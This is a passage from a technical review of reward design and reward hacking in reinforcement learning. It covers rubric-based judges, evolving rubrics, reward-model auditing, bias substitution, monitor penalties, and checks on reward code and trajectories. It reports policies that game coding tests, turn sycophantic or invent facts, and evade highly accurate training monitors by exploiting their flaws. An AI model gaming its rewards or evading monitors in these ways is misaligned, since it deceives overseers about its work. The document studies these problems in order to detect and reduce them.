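So most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was false. Performance on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200 with that judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. HealthBench performance kept improving with the strong judge.

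A better judge doesn't fix a rubric that omits something important. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The padded answer about leaves is therefore fairly typical of what these rubrics encourage.

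Ratings given without a rubric are also a proxy, and the models that give them may penalize long answers more than patients would. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran training only once per setting, and their evidence that criteria about content cause the decline is correlational.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different model and attributed it partly to the rubric staying the same. If a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well-organized" for every prompt at every step, training keeps reinforcing it. They therefore removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, removing the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that the answers' scores remained comparable.

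On science questions, a stronger judge's score for the ordinary run fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Randomly removing about half the criteria at each step reduced the drop to 16.4 points. This is a useful gain for a one-line change, but about three quarters of the decline remained. Random removal also can't add criteria that nobody wrote, which the methods below try to do.

### Criteria drawn from comparisons

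Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria while the policy trains. At each step, their system does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model from before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
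3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and adds them to the human-written rubric.
4. A judge scores the policy's answers on the combined rubric, and training updates the policy.

On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, the policy's win rate was 46.4% after training with the human-written rubric alone and 55.0% after training with the added criteria. After a correction for answer length, the win rates were 28.0% and 30.4%, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. Training with the added criteria also slightly raised the policy's score on human-written rubrics for new prompts, from 61.0 to 63.2. This is some evidence against drift, because that test did not use the added criteria.

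Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound. Let g_U be the direction in which the true reward would push the policy, g_R the direction in which the rubric pushes it, and w_I the weights of the true criteria missing from the rubric. Then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S × ‖w_I‖₁

where S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and ‖w_I‖₁ is the total size of the missing weights. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But the argument assumes that every criterion in the rubric is a true one. If o3-mini adds a spurious criterion with weight v, the same reasoning adds |v| to the total, so an edit can also loosen the bound. The proof doesn't show which kind of criterion a language model tends to write.

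### Rubrics that evolve with the policy

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes reports with citations (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025). Before training, a language model searches the web and writes a rubric for each question. These initial criteria remain throughout training. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads DR Tulu's latest answers and proposes additional criteria to reward strengths the rubric misses and penalise faults. For example, DR Tulu could raise its citation score by copying retrieved text word for word, and a new negative criterion can cancel that gain.

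To keep the list short, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of the answers' scores and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training continued.

Ranking criteria by spread is efficient, but it does not account for their importance. In a group of 16 answers, a criterion that 8 of them meet has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one that 15 meet has a standard deviation of 0.24. The ranking could therefore drop a rule against inventing drug doses and keep a preference about headings, because the policy nearly always follows the dose rule. Deleting a criterion that every answer meets has no effect at that step, since GRPO uses only differences within the group. But if the policy later starts inventing doses and the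 permanent criteria do not include the rule, nothing will penalise it until GPT-4.1 detects the problem and writes the rule again.

*RARE* also replaces criteria once the policy meets them reliably, so it has a similar weakness. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the policy's errors but preserves the requirements that the initial rubric was meant to express. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy and reports more specific, verifiable criteria. Such criteria are easier to judge, but they can still reward the wrong thing, as "cites sources" does.

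All these methods edit the reward of a single policy as it trains, whereas Eureka trains a new policy for each robot reward. The policy can therefore keep habits it learned under an earlier rubric. In a search over robot rewards, training a fresh policy on the winning reward would show whether it won by luck. Testing whether a final rubric is sound in the same way would take a lot of compute, since DR Tulu's final run alone took 27,000 GPU hours.

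### Drift that a benchmark misses

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured rubric drift directly in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. They edited the rubrics a judge used to choose between pairs of answers, then checked how often the judge agreed with human choices on a benchmark and on prompts the benchmark didn't cover.

The most relevant result for ordinary editing comes from rubrics optimised only for the benchmark. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, agreement on the benchmark rose by 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points in all four pairs of datasets. Agreement on the second dataset fell in three pairs, by 0.9, 1.5 and 4.7 points, and rose by 2.4 in the fourth. These results show that a better benchmark score can't rule out drift. The changes on the second dataset are mostly small and vary in direction, so they don't show that well-meant editing usually causes it.

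Deliberate edits caused much more damage, reducing agreement on the second set by up to 27.9 points while still passing the benchmark check. Policies trained on the judge's choices showed the same shift. No comparable experiment has yet tracked an automatically evolving rubric against human choices throughout a long training run.

### Models that judge their own answers

The judge can also be the model being trained, or a copy of it. If a model is rewarded for satisfying a rubric it wrote, it can most easily get full marks by writing a rubric with a single easy criterion, such as "the answer is in English". *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) acknowledges this risk and adds a second reward for satisfying a reference rubric that the model didn't write.

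Other systems also tie the self-written criteria to something outside the model. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model writes criteria for its own reasoning and is rewarded for those criteria when meeting them correlates with correct final answers. *ARCO* (2026) trains a separate rubric model to score each step of a task so that the scores add up to the actual outcome. It also includes a training term that keeps the rubrics close to their original language. Without that term, the rubric model could fit the outcomes while its text degenerated into meaningless tokens. *EvoRubrics* (2026) relies less on outside evidence. Its policy and rubric writer share one base model, train together at every step, and are supposed to generate a useful signal through competition alone.

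The clearest result on self-judging is fairly encouraging. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models in DR Tulu's training with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the policy had gained an average of 4.4 points across four benchmarks, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But the judge stayed fixed while the policy improved, and web searches gave it outside information, so the result provides little evidence about a judge that changes with the policy.

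A judge and a policy with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that the two often develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. Mahmoud and colleagues found a related pattern among judges. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made almost the same mix of errors. For example, both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The study's panel counts an error only when all three members reject the criterion, so it would miss any mistake they shared.

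### Retraining on known exploits

A reward model has no criteria to reword, but developers can search for its weaknesses and train on what they find. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set two models against each other. The Hacker learns to write answers that score highly on a fixed reward model without alerting the Auditor. The Auditor learns to distinguish those answers from good ones, using the reward model's internal activations. Ordinary training then uses an edited reward:

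edited reward = R × A^γ

R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how strongly a low A reduces the reward. With γ = 1, an answer with R = 8 and A = 0.1 earns 0.8. The formula makes sense only for positive rewards, since with the same A and γ it would raise a suspicious answer's score from −4 to −0.4.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

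| | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Retrained reward model | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Games the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining helped in every case and the Auditor helped more, with little loss of helpfulness. But the policy still gamed coding tests nearly five times as often as it had before reinforcement learning. The Auditor also stays fixed during this second stage, on the assumption that a policy in ordinary training will put less pressure on it than the Hacker did.

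Exploits can also spread between tasks. A Hacker trained only to game the coding reward became 22.5% more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, although sycophancy earned it no reward. A developer who fixes the coding reward and checks only code could miss the effect.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Reward models often favour long answers, so a common repair is to charge for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested one with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

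edited reward = R − λ × (number of tokens) ÷ 100

With λ = 8, a 13-token caveat costs about one point of reward. These are the averages over four training runs at each setting:

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. One likely reason the policy became more confident is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers anyway. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning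 alone doesn't explain the change.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify repairs by whether the true reward rises and whether some other bias changes:

| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward rises** | Success | Success with a side effect |
| **True reward falls** | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these four outcomes, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. Their proof uses four cases with identical scores on the fixed set but different starting policies, and the same repair produces a different outcome in each. This can happen because the repaired reward leads the policy to write new answers, which may not resemble those in the fixed set. Measurements on answers from policies trained before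 and after the repair can distinguish the outcomes if they include the true reward and all the relevant biases.

Substitution doesn't happen between every pair of biases. In the training experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly. A length penalty might be expected to increase it, because in a separate analysis of 14,375 answers from eight models, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, and other combinations may behave differently.

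Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve found that trained policies improved but didn't measure the effect on other biases. Those repairs may have worked without side effects. But if a repair shifted the problem to overconfidence, the next edit will probably penalize confidence, which risks shifting the problem again.

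### Penalties from a monitor

A developer can also add a monitor, a classifier that flags suspected reward hacking during training, and deduct reward from the answers it flags. The deduction has to be large enough that cheating earns less on average than failing honestly. Suppose a correct program earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a program that cheats the tests earns 1 before any deduction. If the monitor flags 90% of cheating programs and the deduction only cancels their reward, cheating still earns 0.1 on average, more than an honest failure. The deduction has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If the policy learns a way of cheating that the monitor catches only half the time, the deduction has to exceed 2.

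Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied monitors with a 4-billion-parameter model (the policy) that learned to overwrite the tests in coding problems. Some monitors were language models and others were probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. The policy sometimes learned to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting their systematic flaws. When monitors gave the policy more information through the reward, they suppressed cheating better, but the policy also evaded them more often.

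This trade-off is hard to avoid, because a penalty raises the relative reward of every answer the monitor doesn't flag, including both honest answers and cheats it misses. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy during training, since the penalty has not yet pushed the policy toward cheats the monitor misses.

Including easier problems could also reduce cheating, probably because the policy earns reward more often by solving them. Wong and Engels used their findings to design monitors for two other tasks: medical conversations, where the model had learned to flatter users, and biographies, where it had learned to invent facts. Some of these monitors brought the behaviour back to its level before training, so a monitor with known flaws can still be worth using.

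## Checks on a reward before an agent is trained on it

Training an agent to find out whether its reward is bad takes a lot of compute. Some faults can be found earlier by inspecting the code, and others by calculating the returns of a few trajectories. These checks need no training, so an outer loop could run them after every edit.

### Checking the code

The first test is whether the code runs. Wang and colleagues execute each new reward function on dummy inputs in a sandbox, where it can use only a few harmless commands. If it crashes, the language model gets the error message and up to three more tries. Michel Ma and colleagues ran a similar check for Gran Turismo, using randomly sampled states and actions. Even good models write broken code often enough to make this worthwhile. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues' system rejected 29 revisions by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

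A second test compares the reward's variables and action codes with the documented list. This test can miss a valid code that doesn't mean what the designer intended, as in the DoorKey line meant to reward "moving up". Running action 0 once and checking whether the agent's position changes would catch that mistake.

A third test looks for reward code that appears to check something but doesn't. *CUA-Gym* (2026) generates training tasks for agents that operate a computer, with one language model setting up each task and another writing its reward. In early versions the second model could read the first one's setup scripts, and some of its rewards verified nothing. One set a variable called `chart_verified` to true and then awarded 0.5 because it was true. Another awarded 0.3 if a report file existed, even if the file was empty. The released system hides the setup scripts, scans for these patterns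 and sends back any reward that matches, with the name of the pattern. The scan finds only patterns that someone has listed, so a reward that also required the file to be larger than zero bytes would probably pass, even though an agent could fill the file with anything.

None of these tests would catch the 0.02 bonus for forward steps that made the DoorKey agent walk in circles. The line that adds the bonus is valid code, with the right action and a harmless-looking number. The problem appears only when you add up the rewards for a whole attempt.

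### Sanity checks from driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and applied them to rewards from 19 publications. They studied ten of these publications closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for how the agent acts, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
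| Preference order | A higher return for a trajectory that everyone considers worse |
| Risk tolerance | A higher average return for a gamble that people would refuse |
| Learnable loophole | A bad habit in trained agents that raises their return |
| Missing attribute | No component for an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attribute | Two components for the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill |
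| Trial-and-error design | A reward that designers tuned to suit their agent |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or ending condition |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The loophole check normally starts from a trained agent, but the others don't need one.

The preference check compares a crash with a parked car, and seven of nine published rewards fail it. One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator. As Knox lists it, the reward adds 1 for each unit of progress and 0.05 for each km/h gained, and deducts at most 0.000002 for collision damage. (Two further components, for straying out of lane, don't affect this comparison.) If progress is in metres and the car crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route, the crash earns about 500, because the speed component cancels out when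 the car starts and ends at rest. The parked car earns 0. The collision penalty is so small that driving another hundredth of a millimetre would more than offset it.

A reward can pass this check and still encourage reckless driving. One of the two that passed was for crossing an intersection. It deducts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Say that a crossing takes 40 steps, a crash comes after 20, and a parked car waits out a limit of 100 steps. The returns are then 0.6 for crossing, −1 for staying parked and −10.2 for crashing, which is the right order. To check the risk tolerance, we find the probability of success p at which driving and parking have the same average return:

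0.6p − 10.2(1 − p) = −1, so p ≈ 0.85

With this reward, driving beats parking as long as the car completes about six crossings per crash. Knox and colleagues convert this indifference point into a distance:

distance per collision = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

If the crossing is 50 metres long, that is about one collision every 310 metres. Without the deduction for each step, the agent would need ten crossings per crash to break even, so the deduction, presumably meant to save time, also makes crashing more acceptable.

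By Knox and colleagues' own estimates, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this hardly matters.)

Correcting the penalty may not be enough. Requiring 100,000 km between collisions at our intersection would take a crash penalty of about 3.2 million, against a reward of 1 for getting across. An agent that still drives badly might then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also warn about clipping, a common step in training code that limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, any larger crash penalty is reduced to 1, the same size as the reward for getting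 across.

A simpler check is to describe in words what the return adds up to. If an agent in a maze gets −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, so maximising it minimises the time, which is probably what the designer wants. If the agent instead gets +1 for every step towards the goal, the return counts those steps, and the agent can increase it forever by stepping back and forth.

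Some of the eight checks suit automatic editing poorly. An outer loop designs rewards by trial and error, so it always triggers the seventh check, although Knox and colleagues make an exception for tuning shaping rewards that stay separate from the true reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no automatic framework for validating rewards, and describes searching by hand for unintentionally encouraged behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Comparing fixed trajectories is much easier to automate, because a person can rank them once and a program can recompute their returns after every edit.

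### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the score measures how often the returns agree:

σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

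We can try it on the robot arm and the box of crockery, with two more attempts added. In one the arm pushes gently but stops halfway, and in the other it doesn't move. With invented totals for these (box distance 30, fingertip distance 10 and effort 25 for the half push; 40, 20 and 0 for no movement), the returns are:

| Attempt, best to worst for the owner | Effort weight 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
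| Gentle push | −29 | −27 | −25.8 |
| Half push | −37.5 | −36.3 | −35.5 |
| No movement | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Hard shove | −33 | −27 | −23.4 |

Suppose that the owner ranks five pairs:

| Better | Worse | Effort weight 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | Half push | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Gentle push | No movement | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Half push | No movement | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
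| Gentle push | Hard shove | Agrees | Tied | Disagrees |
| Half push | Hard shove | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **0.45** | **0.20** |

At the middle weight, for example, P = 3, Q = 1 and X₀ = 1, so the score is 2 ÷ √(5 × 4) = 0.45. The original reward scored 0.60 because it was already misspecified, ranking the shove above the half push, and the fall from there to 0.20 is drift. An outer loop could pause for human review whenever the score drops.

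The score can be computed without knowing the true reward, and doubling all the weights doesn't change it. Because it is based on returns, it can detect a change in the discount factor, which a comparison of the code would miss. The same formula can compare two versions of a reward without any human rankings. The first and last versions here rank one pair in five differently, which gives a score of 0.60, but the score doesn't show which version is better.

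### Does the score help?

In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water grid. They were 41% more successful at picking rewards that trained agents well when they could see the score, and 82% preferred having it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the domain expert, had compared pairs of video clips. Each participant saw 15 of these comparisons, along with the returns of both clips in each pair, which were updated whenever the participant changed the weights. Six participants also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained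 on the other five participants' rewards.

The difference is large, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 points. The control group's figures are what we would see if one person's reward had worked every time and the other four people's rewards had never worked. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The result is still encouraging because the control group had the same information and lacked only the summary. The score saved little labour, with an average of 44 weight changes instead of 50, though participants found the work less demanding.

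The Gran Turismo experiments are more discouraging. The filter that discarded half of each round's candidate rewards used a version of this score, calculated from GPT-4.1's comparisons of agents in earlier rounds. Michel Ma and colleagues later pooled 400 of these comparisons and tested how well the score predicted which of two trained agents the model would favour. The score needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than chance, but each round had supplied just ten, so the filter had none in the first round and only 30 in the fourth and last. Ma and colleagues concede that it probably didn't help much. More than 100 comparisons may be needed, since they drew the smaller sets from the same 400 comparisons that they used for the test.

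Ten comparisons are too few. By a rough calculation, a reward that agrees with the judge 70% of the time will typically score between 55% and 85% on ten independent pairs, and between 65% and 75% on a hundred. The ten comparisons also aren't independent, because they involve the same five agents. The Lunar Lander participants may have managed with 15 because they only adjusted weights in a fixed schema and had a person's careful judgements, whereas the racing rewards could contain any code.

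Selecting rewards by this score also risks choosing one that scores well because of the particular pairs in the set. Someone who changes eight weights 44 times while watching the score is optimising it, and an outer loop would do so more thoroughly.

### Distances between rewards

A distance compares two reward functions directly, without rankings. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other won't do, because doubling every reward changes all the numbers and no behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes such irrelevant differences first. It rewrites each reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a in a standard form:

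C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of recorded transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

Identical preferences give 0, unrelated rewards give 0.71 and opposite rewards give 1.

To see the first step at work, take a robot that is either on or off its charging pad and earns 1 for every step that ends on the pad. A second version uses potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. It adds 1.8 for ending a step on the pad and deducts 2 for starting one there (γ = 0.9):

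| Step | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off the pad | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Drives onto the pad | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Leaves the pad | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Stays on the pad | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.81, which would give a distance of 0.31. Their standard forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC also ignores a constant added to every step. This is correct in a task that never ends, but Knox points out that the constant is harmless only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. In DoorKey, where reaching the goal ends the attempt, an extra 0.02 for every step would reward the agent for not finishing. Yet EPIC would give a distance of 0 between the original and changed rewards if the data contained only ordinary steps.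 The data should therefore include the finished state, where the agent stays and earns nothing.

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D ÷ (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward, and K measures how much more often the best policies make some transition than it appears in the data. If the data omit a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K works and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is also loose. When every reward is 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 2 ÷ (1 − γ), so the bound adds no information once D reaches 1/8, even with perfect coverage.

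EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions, combines states at random, so it may need the reward for an impossible transition, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model's training data contains no such transitions, so its output for them can be almost anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to stay close to possible transitions. They compared two learned rewards for a simulated arm. Agents trained on the first earned 82 points under the true reward, and agents trained on the second earned 33. EPIC placed the second closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the first), while DARD ranked them correctly. DARD works poorly, though, when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, as they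 do when the reward changes smoothly with distance and the time steps are short.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions with stronger guarantees. These distances are also unaffected by any change that leaves the average reward for each state and action the same.

| Distance | What it needs besides the two rewards | What its inventors prove |
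|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Recorded transitions | An upper bound on regret between best policies |
| DARD | Recorded transitions and a model of the environment | No bound on regret |
| STARC | The environment, or samples from it | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret |

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. When the distance is small, switching to any policy that the second reward ranks higher is guaranteed to lose little under the first. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, while EPIC and DARD both had 0.78. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In a simulated arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, which should have been 0, and 1.71 between opposite ones. The estimates still ranked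 five test rewards sensibly, but noise that large could easily hide a small edit to a reward.

### Distance from the last version is not distance from intent

An outer loop could compute one of these distances after every edit, which takes little time compared with training. Gleave and colleagues computed a rough EPIC estimate for a set of simple rewards in 17 seconds. The loop should measure the distance from the first version as well as from the previous one, because ten edits that each move the reward by 0.03 can add up to a distance of 0.3.

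The distance between the original and edited rewards doesn't show whether an edit was good, since a good repair may change the reward a lot and a new loophole may change it only a little. Measuring the distance from the designer's intent requires a reward function that expresses that intent, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards from several different methods and trusting the largest cluster. This is less convincing when language models write all the rewards, since the rewards may share the same mistakes.

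Similarity to a trusted human-written reward is a poor check on a generated one. Michel Ma and colleagues measured how closely each generated racing reward matched the expert-written one for GT Sophy. Closer matches were only weakly associated with better finishes (the correlation with finishing position, where lower is better, was −0.18). Reviewers can therefore use the distance between two rewards to decide which edits to look at first, but not to approve them.

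### Trajectories that nobody has recorded

Every test that uses trajectories depends on which trajectories it includes. Before anyone lowered the effort weight, the robot arm had little incentive to shove the box, so a library of its old attempts might contain only the gentle push, the half push and the attempt without movement. On the three pairs these attempts form, the alignment score is a perfect 1 at all three weights.

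Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this weakness. In a maze where the agent has to go round a wall to reach its goal, their "Mirage" reward matches the true one everywhere except near a distant spot, which pays more than the goal. These are its EPIC distances from the true reward, with data from three sources:

| Source of the data | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
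| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

Random movement rarely reached the spot and the expert had no reason to go there, so with data from either source alone, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than a learned reward whose agents performed almost perfectly. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Mixing the two sources exposed the problem because the expert got round the wall and the random moves then led away from the goal.

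Learned reward models have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model can be accurate on its data and still produce a policy with high regret, mainly because training moves the policy away from those data. Mixing policies helps only if some of them happen to come near the loophole, and a designer can't ensure that without knowing where it is. An agent trained on the edited reward has an incentive to find the loophole.

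## Checks on the behaviour a reward produces

An agent trained on an edited reward produces new trajectories, including some that exploit any loophole it finds. Someone still has to spot the loophole, preferably after a short trial and without watching every trajectory.

### Comparing return with success

Wang and colleagues apply the rule from the first section to a trial of 500 attempts, flagging possible gaming if the average return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. This rule easily flags the DoorKey agent that walked in circles, since its bonuses could add up to 12.8 per attempt. The language model then revises its old code using the warning and the trial's results. After at most three rounds, the system trains a new agent on the final reward.

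The rule misses loopholes when the agent still succeeds moderately often. The DoorKey function that rewarded the agent for holding the key led to a 29% success rate in its trial, which is above the limit, so it wouldn't have triggered the warning. The rule also misses anything the success test doesn't measure, such as broken crockery.

The rule can also raise false alarms. A later version of the DoorKey reward gave 0.5 for each milestone. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but hasn't found the goal yet, would earn 1.0 with a success rate of zero. The rule would flag this agent even though it is making good progress.

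An outer loop could also remove the warning but leave the loophole in place. If the language model divides every reward by 30, including the reward for reaching the goal, the circling agent collects about 0.43 and the warning disappears, but the best policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues don't report a case of this, but a model that has been told its reward is too generous might well do it by accident.

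### How much the warnings contribute

With this procedure, success on KeyCorridor, the harder corridor task, rose to 86.7%, from 31.2% for rewards written in one attempt. To find out why, Wang and colleagues varied what the language model received between rounds. These are averages over about ten runs:

| Feedback to the language model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metrics | 68.6% | 11.5% |
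| Metrics and a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Metrics, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list, used for every reward, warns against the mistakes described earlier, such as per-step bonuses and misread action codes. On KeyCorridor, it closed 59 points of the 75-point gap between bare metrics and the full system. The remaining gaps are too uncertain to credit to the warnings. On DoorKey, a single run that reached 1% without them and 100% with them accounts for almost all of the ten-point difference.

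Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that the model could have had before it wrote anything. A stricter comparison measured what refinement added when the model had that advice and a full description of the environment from the start. With Claude Opus 5, success on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

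Selecting among a few candidate rewards may work as well as refinement with warnings. In another control, Haiku wrote two rewards, and the system chose between them after a trial. Haiku then wrote two revisions using metrics alone, and the best reward went on to full training. This control used as many model calls and attempts as refinement with warnings. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings, though these differences could be due to chance.

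Wang and colleagues also removed one warning at a time, with three runs per setting. Without the gaming warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they attribute to false alarms that led the model to damage good rewards. That is plausible, but three runs establish little. In the same test, removing the warning for stalled learning cut success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning requires more than 1,000 attempts and could not have appeared in a 500-attempt trial. They keep the gaming warning partly as a safeguard on a third task, UnlockPickup, where success was slightly higher without it (25% against 21%).

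Tuning the thresholds doesn't look like an easy fix. Raising the return limit from 0.3 to 1.0 increased success on DoorKey from 80% to 99% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%, with at most five runs per setting. Longer trials seem more promising. Average success on KeyCorridor was 40% with 500 attempts per trial and 100% with 800, though over only three runs.

### Why the rule misfires on running robots

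HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that earn a dense reward for moving forward. Their tasks have no finish line, so the software records every attempt as unsuccessful. An average return of around 2,000 with a success rate of zero triggers the rule every time. The language model then classifies the behaviour as reward hacking and removes components that were helping the robot learn.

On Hopper, refinement with these false alarms led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of attempts. The main reason for the gap was probably shorter training rather than the false alarms. The refinement process used 600 of its 1,600 attempts on trials and then discarded the agents trained in them, and performance on Hopper improves mostly with longer training.

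Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares the average return in the two halves of a trial. The new rule triggers a warning if the return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms, but Hopper's return was still only 472, and HalfCheetah performed about as well as it did with a reward written in one attempt.

The new rule can detect a reward that the agent isn't learning from, but not one that the agent is gaming, because the return rises whether the agent is learning to run or exploiting a loophole. An outer loop that used only this rule could therefore choose a reward that is easy to exploit. To catch exploits, the designer needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the reward, such as distance travelled without falling or a person's rating of the gait.

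### Training copies of the same agent

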